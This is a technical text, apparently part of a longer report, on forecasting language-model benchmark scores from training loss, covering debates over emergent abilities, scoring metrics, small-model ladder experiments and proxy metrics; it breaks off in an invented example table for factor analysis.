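The rule that turns a model's probabilities into a benchmark score can also stretch the vertical axis, sometimes severely. As models get larger, their loss falls smoothly, but some task scores stay near zero or at the level of guessing and then rise suddenly, which researchers call emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Researchers disagree about whether the models themselves change suddenly or the jumps come only from the scoring.

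### Answers that must be exactly right

Many benchmarks give credit only if the whole answer matches the expected one. Let the answer have k tokens, and let q be the probability that the model gets the next token right when everything before it is right. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

P = q^k

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| q | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
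|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

As q rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss falls by about two thirds, but the score stays near zero. The score then rises from 12% to 82% as q goes from 0.90 to 0.99, although the loss falls by only 0.1 nats.

Since q = e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss per token, P is also e^(−kℓ). Suppose ℓ follows a scaling law in the number of parameters N, with no floor because a sum has only one right answer. Then

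P = exp(−k·c·N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. This formula contains no threshold. But on the usual chart, with N on a logarithmic axis and P on an ordinary one, it gives a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, and the climb comes later for longer answers. A 50% success rate requires a q of 0.966 for 20 tokens and 0.9993 for 1,000. The formula suits short, fixed answers better than the long tasks of an agent, which can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it.

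Using one q for every item is also a simplification. If q is 1.00 on half the items and 0.90 on the other half, the average is 0.95, but the model gets 56% of the answers right instead of the 36% it would get if q were 0.95 on every item. Two models with nearly the same average loss can therefore have very different scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the formula in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to argue that some reported emergence came from researchers' choice of metric. They tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact matching, scores on the longer answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to reach the right answer. The expected distance is roughly k(1 − q), which is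 linear in q, and the scores now improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models were sometimes right and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as q^k predicts.

The same team examined the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand. More than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact matching and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option is the most probable and 0 otherwise. The team also produced emergence deliberately by choosing the metric. In a family of small networks that compress and restore images, the average error fell smoothly as network size increased, but the share of images restored with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

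This explains the arithmetic results well, though Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo didn't claim that it explains every jump. A smoother metric also doesn't help anyone who needs the exact answer: an account number with one wrong digit out of 20 is useless, even if its edit distance is small. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object on these grounds in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother metric leaves the sudden rise in exact matches unexplained. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, and that they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise sharply. A smooth metric helps forecasters only if they can reliably convert it back into the score they need.

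### From log-probability to multiple-choice accuracy

Long answers can't be the whole explanation, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the calculation of such scores in five families of open models, on twelve benchmarks. Accuracy comes from the model's probabilities in four stages:

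1. The log-probability of the correct option, log p(correct). This is the loss on that option with the sign reversed, and it takes into account everything the model could have written instead.
2. The probability itself, p(correct).
3. The correct option's share of the probability on the available options, p(correct) / Σ p(option i).
4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

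For every item, the researchers calculated how closely each of these quantities followed training compute across the models of a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they found the following:

| Stage | Items whose correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Share among the available options | About 40% |
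| Accuracy | Lower still |

The second stage doesn't change the correlation here because the correlation depends only on how the models rank, and exponentiation preserves the ranking. The fall from 90% to 40% occurs when the calculation includes the wrong options. The last stage loses more information by reducing each share to a 0 or a 1. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across all combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the quantities kept this order in at least 82% of cases with one kind of correlation and 90% with another.

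A hypothetical question with four options shows how the wrong options keep the task score from tracking loss. Two of the wrong options each have a fixed probability of 0.01, and any probability not assigned to the four options goes to other text.

| Model | Correct option | Main wrong option | Loss on correct option | Share of correct option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 | 29% | 0 |
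| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05 | 3.22 | 36% | 0 |
| Large | 0.06 | 0.055 | 2.81 | 44% | 1 |

From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the correct option doubles and the loss falls by 0.69 nats, but accuracy stays at zero because the model still gives a wrong option more probability. The next improvement in loss is smaller, yet accuracy rises from 0 to 1. If the probability of the main wrong option had risen to 0.09 in the medium model, the correct option's share would have fallen to 27%, but the loss would have improved by the same amount because it depends only on the probability of the correct option.

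Something similar happens in real models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared the perplexity of correct and incorrect options on BIG-Bench tasks. Both perplexities fell together at first, as the models got better at predicting that kind of text in general. On tasks where accuracy rose suddenly, the rise came at about the point where the two perplexities began to diverge. Wei and colleagues found the same divergence between correct and incorrect options in another model family.

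A single item that flips from 0 to 1 doesn't make a whole benchmark jump, because the benchmark averages over many items. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes accuracy at scale s as the probability that an underlying score Z passes a threshold τ:

A(s) = P(Z(s) > τ)

The average score rises gradually if items differ widely in difficulty, because they pass the threshold at different scales. It jumps if many items pass at nearly the same scale, for instance because they all depend on one skill, such as answering with a letter.

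Errors in predicting the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out over many items, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects the score only when one of them is close to becoming more probable than the correct option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each item, which might show in advance when the correct option will become the most probable. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, but that the probabilities of wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one. They didn't test whether such trends can forecast a larger model's performance.

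The chain from loss to score is harder to follow for free-text answers because there is no list of options to compare. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) measured whether answers that a model assigns higher probability are more often correct. The result depended on the dataset. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, models without post-training often showed a strong negative correlation, meaning their likelier answers tended to be worse, while post-trained models showed a small positive one.

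### Measuring success rates near zero

A model that scores zero may still have a success rate too small for the test to detect. If a model solves each of 200 items with probability 1 in 10,000, a test with one attempt per item will show no successes 98% of the time. A model ten times as likely to solve each item would still score zero about 82% of the time.

More attempts make the difference visible. Hu and colleagues developed PassUntil, which samples answers to an item until r of them pass the test and estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 attempts. The success rate can't in general be calculated from the loss on a reference answer, although that would take less computation, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and even one fixed string can be divided into tokens in several ways.

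With such a small r, the estimates are noisy and tend to be too high, because a lucky early success raises the estimate a lot. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. With r at 2, it is about 2 in 1,000. This matters less when comparing models measured in the same way than when stating how often a model succeeds.

The researchers trained models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They used the exponential formula for exact answers, in which log(−log P) is a straight line against log N. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results had a similar form. The hardest items gave too few successes to fit a line, so for those the researchers also used the loss on the correct answer, after learning from easier items how loss related to success.

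| Test | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The first prediction is off by only 0.05% of the measured value, but the last is off by 19%, so the near-perfect match is probably partly luck. The predictions also extended only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters. Still, this method found usable trends on the last two tasks, where a conventional test would have shown almost nothing. The method requires tasks on which guessing fails, because on a question with four options, a quarter of random answers pass, which hides any small improvement.

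### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of items, and whether it has an identifiable mechanism. Some of the evidence that jumps survive a change of metric is weak. Wei and colleagues found that three text-generation tasks still jumped under BLEU and ROUGE, metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed with simulations that these metrics are sharp too. BLEU normally counts matching runs of up to four words, so even a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

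Part of the case against emergence rests on the Brier score, which a model can improve without learning any answers, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all options, so lower is better. On questions with four equally frequent answers, a model that always puts all its probability on A scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 shows that ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported that jumps in the LaMDA models' performance disappeared under the Brier score, but Du, Zeng and colleagues read the published charts as showing that only the largest model beat the guessing level on the four tasks in question. If so, the smooth curve mostly shows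 models becoming less overconfident.

Du and colleagues then tested their own models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The probability of the correct option stayed at the guessing level and began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen far enough. The Brier score improved earlier, but didn't beat guessing until loss reached the same point. This is better evidence of a real change, because both metrics are continuous and the comparison accounts for guessing.

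Researchers also disagree about how to count jumps. The mirage study used an emergence score that divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, below the mirage study's threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists some tasks as discontinuous whatever the metric, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

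Repeated sampling can show whether a rise is steeper than the exponential formula predicts. Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely for the researchers to judge. They proved that having many steps would not explain the acceleration if each step followed the formula at its own rate, because the hardest step would eventually limit success on the whole task and growth would slow. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this idea fitted well, but each task had only 20 questions and the researchers did not look inside the models for the mechanisms.

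*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, such as word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests the mirage argument most directly, examining why a few abilities remain "stubbornly emergent" under continuous metrics. Most studies train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained many, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data.

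In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that had learned a general method and models that had not. To check whether exact-match scoring caused this split, the researchers also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure of the worst mistake, and the results still fell into two groups.

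The sudden jump in a chart can then come from comparing a failed run at one model size with a successful run at the next. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, even where the most common result jumped. There was still an abrupt change at one size, below which no run succeeded and just above which some did very well. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its upper layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near 0% because the model never learned the required answer format, and others scored 25% or more. The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth peak across runs. A model three times larger learned the format in every run. These experiments show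 that a smooth metric doesn't always remove a jump, but they used small or partly reset models, and training on the test's format can itself produce apparent emergence.

The frequency of such cases is less certain. Zhao and colleagues put it at 8% of the tasks with sharp rises, citing the mirage study. But in that study, 92% of emergent abilities appeared under two named metrics. The remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, which may also be sharp, so the figure isn't the share of tasks that stay emergent under smooth metrics.

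If large models split into groups in the same way, a forecaster must estimate both the probability that a training run produces a model with the ability and the score such a model would get. A company that trains only one model at its largest size sees only one outcome, and the pretraining loss may not indicate which group that model belongs to.

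## Training experiments that predict task scores from loss

Researchers can test whether loss predicts ability by training a series of small models, using them to forecast a larger model's task scores, and then training the larger model to check the forecasts. Companies and academic groups have run several such experiments since 2023. Some forecasts came within a point or two of the actual score and others missed badly, depending on the task, the training text and the difference in size between the small models and the large one.

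### A direct forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results by fitting a curve to the pass rates of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did not use the loss on text for this forecast. It could forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with about a tenth of that compute. Small models almost never solve a programming problem, so their pass rates contain little information, but researchers can measure even a tiny model's loss precisely.

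OpenAI also named a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and judges whether it was worth taking, given the odds. In the hard cases, a sensible bet lost or a foolish one won. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on these questions, but GPT-4 did well.

The reach of such direct forecasts is uncertain. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtested them by predicting the pass rate of an existing open model, Pythia-12B, from smaller models alone. The forecasts were useful as long as the smaller models included some within a factor of about 100 of Pythia-12B's compute. Without those, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The result covers one benchmark and one family of models, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's thousandfold forecast, but it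 suggests that a developer shouldn't count on forecasting that far ahead.

### From compute to task loss, from task loss to accuracy

Small models often score no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, even while their loss on the correct answers, known as task loss, is already improving. A two-step forecast therefore predicts a large model's task loss first and then converts it into accuracy.

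Meta used the method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a line relating training compute to task loss on ARC Challenge. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy. The second fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs but had different training text and a different tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens). The large model used about 3,800 times the compute of the biggest small run, and the accuracy forecast was only slightly too low. Meta showed this only for ARC Challenge, so it is hard to know how typical the success was.

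Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on eight tasks and also reported the predictions that missed. Their "ladder" had 16 models in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text that the Chinchilla law recommends. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two open models from the OLMo 2 series, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

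For the first step they used the Chinchilla formula with task loss in place of ordinary loss. They divided the loss by the answer's length in bytes, to make it depend less on the tokenizer. The second step was

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where a, b, k and L₀ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each task. The curve runs from the guessing level at high loss to nearly 100% at low loss. They fitted it to about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, and added an artificial point at zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve from going astray.

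On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error across all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When the researchers predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, without using loss, the average error was above 30 points.

The errors of the separate steps, here for the 7-billion-parameter model and as percentages of the true value, show where forecasts go wrong:

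| Task | Task loss | Accuracy, from the true loss | Accuracy, from the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC Challenge, the errors in forecasting loss and in converting loss to accuracy added up. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was good but the conversion to accuracy wasn't. On BoolQ, using the inaccurate loss forecast gave a better forecast of accuracy than using the true loss, because the two errors cancelled. An accurate final forecast therefore doesn't prove that both steps were sound. Bhagia and colleagues had left BoolQ out of their eight main tasks because its results were too noisy.

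They also found a way to identify unreliable forecasts in advance. The more the largest ladder model's task loss varied between checkpoints, the larger the error in converting task loss to accuracy tended to be (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter target). Using ordinary loss on web text instead of task loss sometimes improved the forecasts. It cut the error from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge but did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. A developer can't know beforehand which loss will work better for a new task.

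The design avoided some of the harder problems. In the usual multiple-choice format, a model picks a letter, but only models with at least several billion parameters can do this, and those in the ladder were too small. The researchers instead compared the loss on the full text of each option. They tested both target models before the last stage of pretraining, and so before any post-training. A forecast for a third target model, with 32 billion parameters, had larger errors.

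### Accurate averages, poor forecasts of single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks. They related it to the loss on general web text:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that the curve approaches at very high loss, and k and γ set how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. The formula for exact answers in the previous section is the special case where ε and k are 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, which makes 1 − Err the probability of getting every token right. Gadre and colleagues fitted all three constants to data.

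"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" reports experiments on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. Many of the models were trained on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. This practice, called over-training, is common because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one. The loss forecasts were within 0.7% even when the target run used 300 times the compute of all the small runs together. Predicting task errors took more compute relative to the target, which used only 20 times as much as the runs behind the forecast.

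For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the forecasts of the error rate missed by these percentages of the true value:

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 82% | 26% | 2% |

Averaging across tasks removes most of the irregularities in single tasks, but a company can't use the average to learn about one ability. The 0.05% error was also partly luck. When the researchers removed only the largest model from the fit, the error rose to 10.64%.

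Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model had beaten guessing by 10 points, to ensure that they measured signal instead of noise. They left predictions for single tasks, harder tests and the effect of post-training to later research.

### A common threshold in loss

Du and colleagues asked whether models of different sizes perform alike once they reach the same loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks. On each benchmark, all three models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss. Another 28 smaller models, which varied in size and amount of training text, showed the same pattern. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.95 or stronger on ten of the twelve benchmarks.

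The loss at which scores on MMLU and C-Eval began to rise was about 2.2, and it was about the same for the school mathematics test GSM8K and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. Let η be the threshold. The score above guessing is zero while L is higher than η, and rises as L falls below it. If loss follows the scaling law L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, the ability appears once

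N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The formula gives the required model size only if η is already known. Researchers can find η only by training a model whose loss falls below it, because every model whose loss is above η scores at chance. The formula could therefore help a developer plan a second series of models trained on the same text, but it can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

The loss value 2.2 also has no meaning outside the experiment, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. To compare models trained on different text, Du and colleagues suggest computing every model's loss on the same public set of text, which raises the problem of choosing that text.

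### How often the trend is regular

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data separately. On 18 tasks (39%), the results formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, as the fitted formulas assume. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. CommonsenseQA, one of these 28, was among the 17 tasks in the accurately predicted average.

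Their second test concerned the text on which researchers compute the loss. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At equal loss, the training text that seemed to give better task scores depended on the text used for measuring:

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code in 100 programming languages |
|---|---|---|
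| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The models and their task scores are the same in both columns. A likely reason for the change is that RedPajama includes program code and C4 contains almost none. Training on RedPajama lowers the loss on code without necessarily helping with questions about everyday life, so a RedPajama model needs a lower code loss than a C4 model to reach the same HellaSwag score. A developer who uses such a chart to pick the better training text could choose either one, depending on which text the loss is measured on.

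Finally, Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project, from which they took 200 checkpoints with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The projects had ten tasks in common, and three of them behaved differently:

- CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in the other project's. Gadre and colleagues had given fewer answer options per question.
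- BoolQ showed no trend in the second project, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend is visible over Gadre's wider range.
- MMLU scores improved in both, but with a different shape and much more noise in one than in the other.

Lourie and colleagues note that all their data come from two earlier projects, which may share unnoticed biases. They also note that their results show forecasts are unreliable under current practice, but don't show that they must remain so. Training neural networks was also notoriously unreliable at first, and became routine as people learned how to do it.

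The 39% figure covers only 46 tasks and models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, many of them much smaller. A task on which such models can only guess will show no trend, even if larger models later improve on it. Sudden jumps count as irregular because they don't fit a straight line. The S-shaped curve of Bhagia and colleagues could describe some of them, but it helps only if the small models have already reached the bend. Lourie and colleagues draw the safest conclusion, that a forecaster has to establish a regular trend for each task and setup before relying on it.

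### Holding the training text fixed

Two of the critics, Lourie and Cho, wrote the most constructive reply, *Small-Scale Experiments*, with two researchers at Meta. The paper accepts that task scores are hard to predict, but argues that if loss tracks capability whenever the pretraining data stays the same, a researcher can look for the design with the lowest loss without predicting any score.

The evidence that loss tracks capability in this way comes mainly from earlier work. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to see what determines the relation between a model's loss on one kind of text and its loss on another. Pretraining data mattered most, while model size, tokenizer, training settings and architecture made almost no difference. For example, a LLaMA model and a Mamba model, which process text in very different ways, followed nearly the same curve when they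 had the same data and tokenizer. However, the study did not test the conversion from loss to score, where several of the ladder's forecasts went wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* checked a few tasks easy enough for small models, such as ARC Easy, and found that two different architectures followed a common trend on them.

The paper also suggests that small experiments have a poor reputation because researchers hadn't tuned their models well enough. Every training run has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose, such as the size of each update. The paper's researchers fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it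 was accurate.

Small models need a wide search because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will therefore underestimate how well small models can perform, more than larger ones, and get the slope of the curve wrong. A wide search is possible because small models take little compute to train. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

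Long-range forecasts remained unreliable even with better tuning. The researchers fitted the law to several fresh samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the fits gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. A forecast across many orders of magnitude depends heavily on that estimate, and small models' losses are too far above the irreducible loss to pin it down.

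### Surrogates built from expert solutions

Another response is to replace loss with a proxy closer to the task. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a worked solution to a problem and examine its predictions for each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it is shown the earlier ones. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the measurement takes very little compute.

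Each of their proxy metrics is a weighted average over the tokens t of the solution:

Φ = Σ w_t · m_t / Σ w_t

For example, m_t might be 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most probable and 0 otherwise, and w_t might be larger for rare tokens. If m_t is −ln p and every weight is 1, Φ is the ordinary loss on the solution. Ten choices of m_t and eight of w_t give 80 metrics. The researchers used three strong open models as the "experts" and kept the models' wrong solutions as well as the correct ones.

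In the first test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They chose or fitted each proxy on four of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Basis of the ranking | Average rank correlation with true scores |
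|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined | 0.81 |

Loss on the solutions did no better than loss on unrelated web text, so choosing relevant text isn't enough to make loss comparable between model families. The combined proxies do have a real advantage, but the comparison somewhat overstates it, because the researchers fitted them using the true scores of most of the same models on four other benchmarks, while the loss figures used no scores. Developers often have such scores, and in that case the method is fair.

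The second test was about choosing training text. An earlier project had trained a model with a billion parameters on each of 25 collections of text, which gave a true ranking of the collections. The best proxy, using models with only 4 million parameters, put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order. A developer would need about 10,000 times as much compute to do as well with ordinary benchmark scores. An accuracy of 85% still leaves about 45 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order.

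The third test used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to predict the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute alone. On HellaSwag, the prediction from the proxy was off by 0.3 points and the one from loss by 9.4. But loss was more accurate on three of the ten benchmarks, including ARC Easy, where its error was 0.1 points and the proxy's was 4.9.

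No single proxy worked best everywhere. This last test covered one model's training run, so it didn't test forecasts from small models to a large one. Patel and colleagues haven't tried the method on agents. Patel (2026) expects in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to obtain than a complete test environment. That is plausible for mathematics. For an agent, one written solution is a weaker guide, because the agent may approach the task differently and must deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

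### After reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments stop at the end of pretraining, but people use models that have also gone through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied chess models that were pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on written reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. Pretraining loss predicted how often the finished models solved a problem on the first attempt. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. The slope of that improvement rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

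The researchers combined these results into a joint scaling law that predicts the final score from the number of parameters, the number of pretraining tokens and the compute for reinforcement learning. According to this law, the share of the budget that should go to reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. A check on a language model with a billion parameters gave similar results. With more mathematical text in pretraining (from 10 to 200 billion tokens), the model did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster. But the law's slope describes improvement only over a limited range, and the law may not carry over to work that is harder to score than chess, which has clear rules and an exact test of success.

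Other results are less favourable to predicting task scores from loss. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with similar pretraining loss differed substantially after fine-tuning, and work by Springer and colleagues in which longer pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. Du and colleagues had already responded to the first finding, arguing that Liu's theory applies to models close to the lowest possible loss and that large language models are still far from it. The second finding is harder to dismiss, because it means that a developer can lower the pretraining loss and end up with a worse fine-tuned model.

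Even a task score can mislead if the developer measures it before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training longer on the same fine-tuning examples can raise the score before reinforcement learning but lower it afterward. Adding more fine-tuning examples improved Mistral models' scores both before and after reinforcement learning. It also substantially improved Qwen3 models' scores before reinforcement learning, but did not change their final scores.

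Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a better early indicator. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that models with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Beyond Validation Loss* cites evidence that pass@k with a large k can predict the result of reinforcement learning better than the score after fine-tuning.

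An example shows why this might be so. Suppose one model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both score 10% on a single attempt. With 32 attempts per problem, the first still solves 10% and the second solves about 97%. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so the second model can learn from successes on nearly every problem, while the first succeeds only on problems it already solves every time. However, pass@k is a benchmark score, so a developer who relies on it has gone back to testing the model on tasks, with more attempts than usual.

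### Choosing between training recipes

Loss extrapolation works well when a developer only has to choose the better of two designs, since errors that affect both equally don't matter. It works even better when the goal is low loss itself, as when dividing a training budget between model size and amount of text. From small runs, Meta estimated that its largest Llama 3 model should have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it settled on 405 billion parameters. The loss curves were flat around the optimum, so a moderate error in the scaling law would have raised the loss only slightly.

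Choosing an architecture is slightly harder. *Small-Scale Experiments* compared two positions for the layers that keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, either before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The field once took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The researchers tested both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached a lower loss over these sizes. The forecast for larger models depended on whether the two designs had the same irreducible loss. If they did, pre-norm stayed ahead, but if each had its own, the fitted curves put post-norm ahead at some larger size. The researchers preferred pre-norm because they trusted the curves most near the sizes they had tested.

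Loss is least reliable for choosing training text, because changing the text changes the relation between loss and capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* excludes this use. Meta did use small runs to compare mixtures of text, but before adopting the most promising one, it trained a larger model on it and tested that model on benchmarks. The larger test is needed because a change of text can affect small and large models differently. In another experiment, Meta added the training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder mathematics test, at the end of pretraining. This raised the GSM8K result of its 8-billion-parameter model by 24% but made almost no difference to its 405-billion-parameter model.

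## Statistical comparisons across released models

Training a series of models is expensive, and outsiders can't reproduce a commercial series because they don't have the training text. But companies and independent testers have published thousands of benchmark results, which researchers can arrange in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. If scores on different benchmarks are correlated across models, a few numbers per model may summarise the table and even predict a missing column.

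### Factor analysis on a small table

Here are invented scores, in percent, for five models on four tests:

| Model | Algebra | Physics | Bug repair | Office work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 32.5 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 42.5 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 52.5 |
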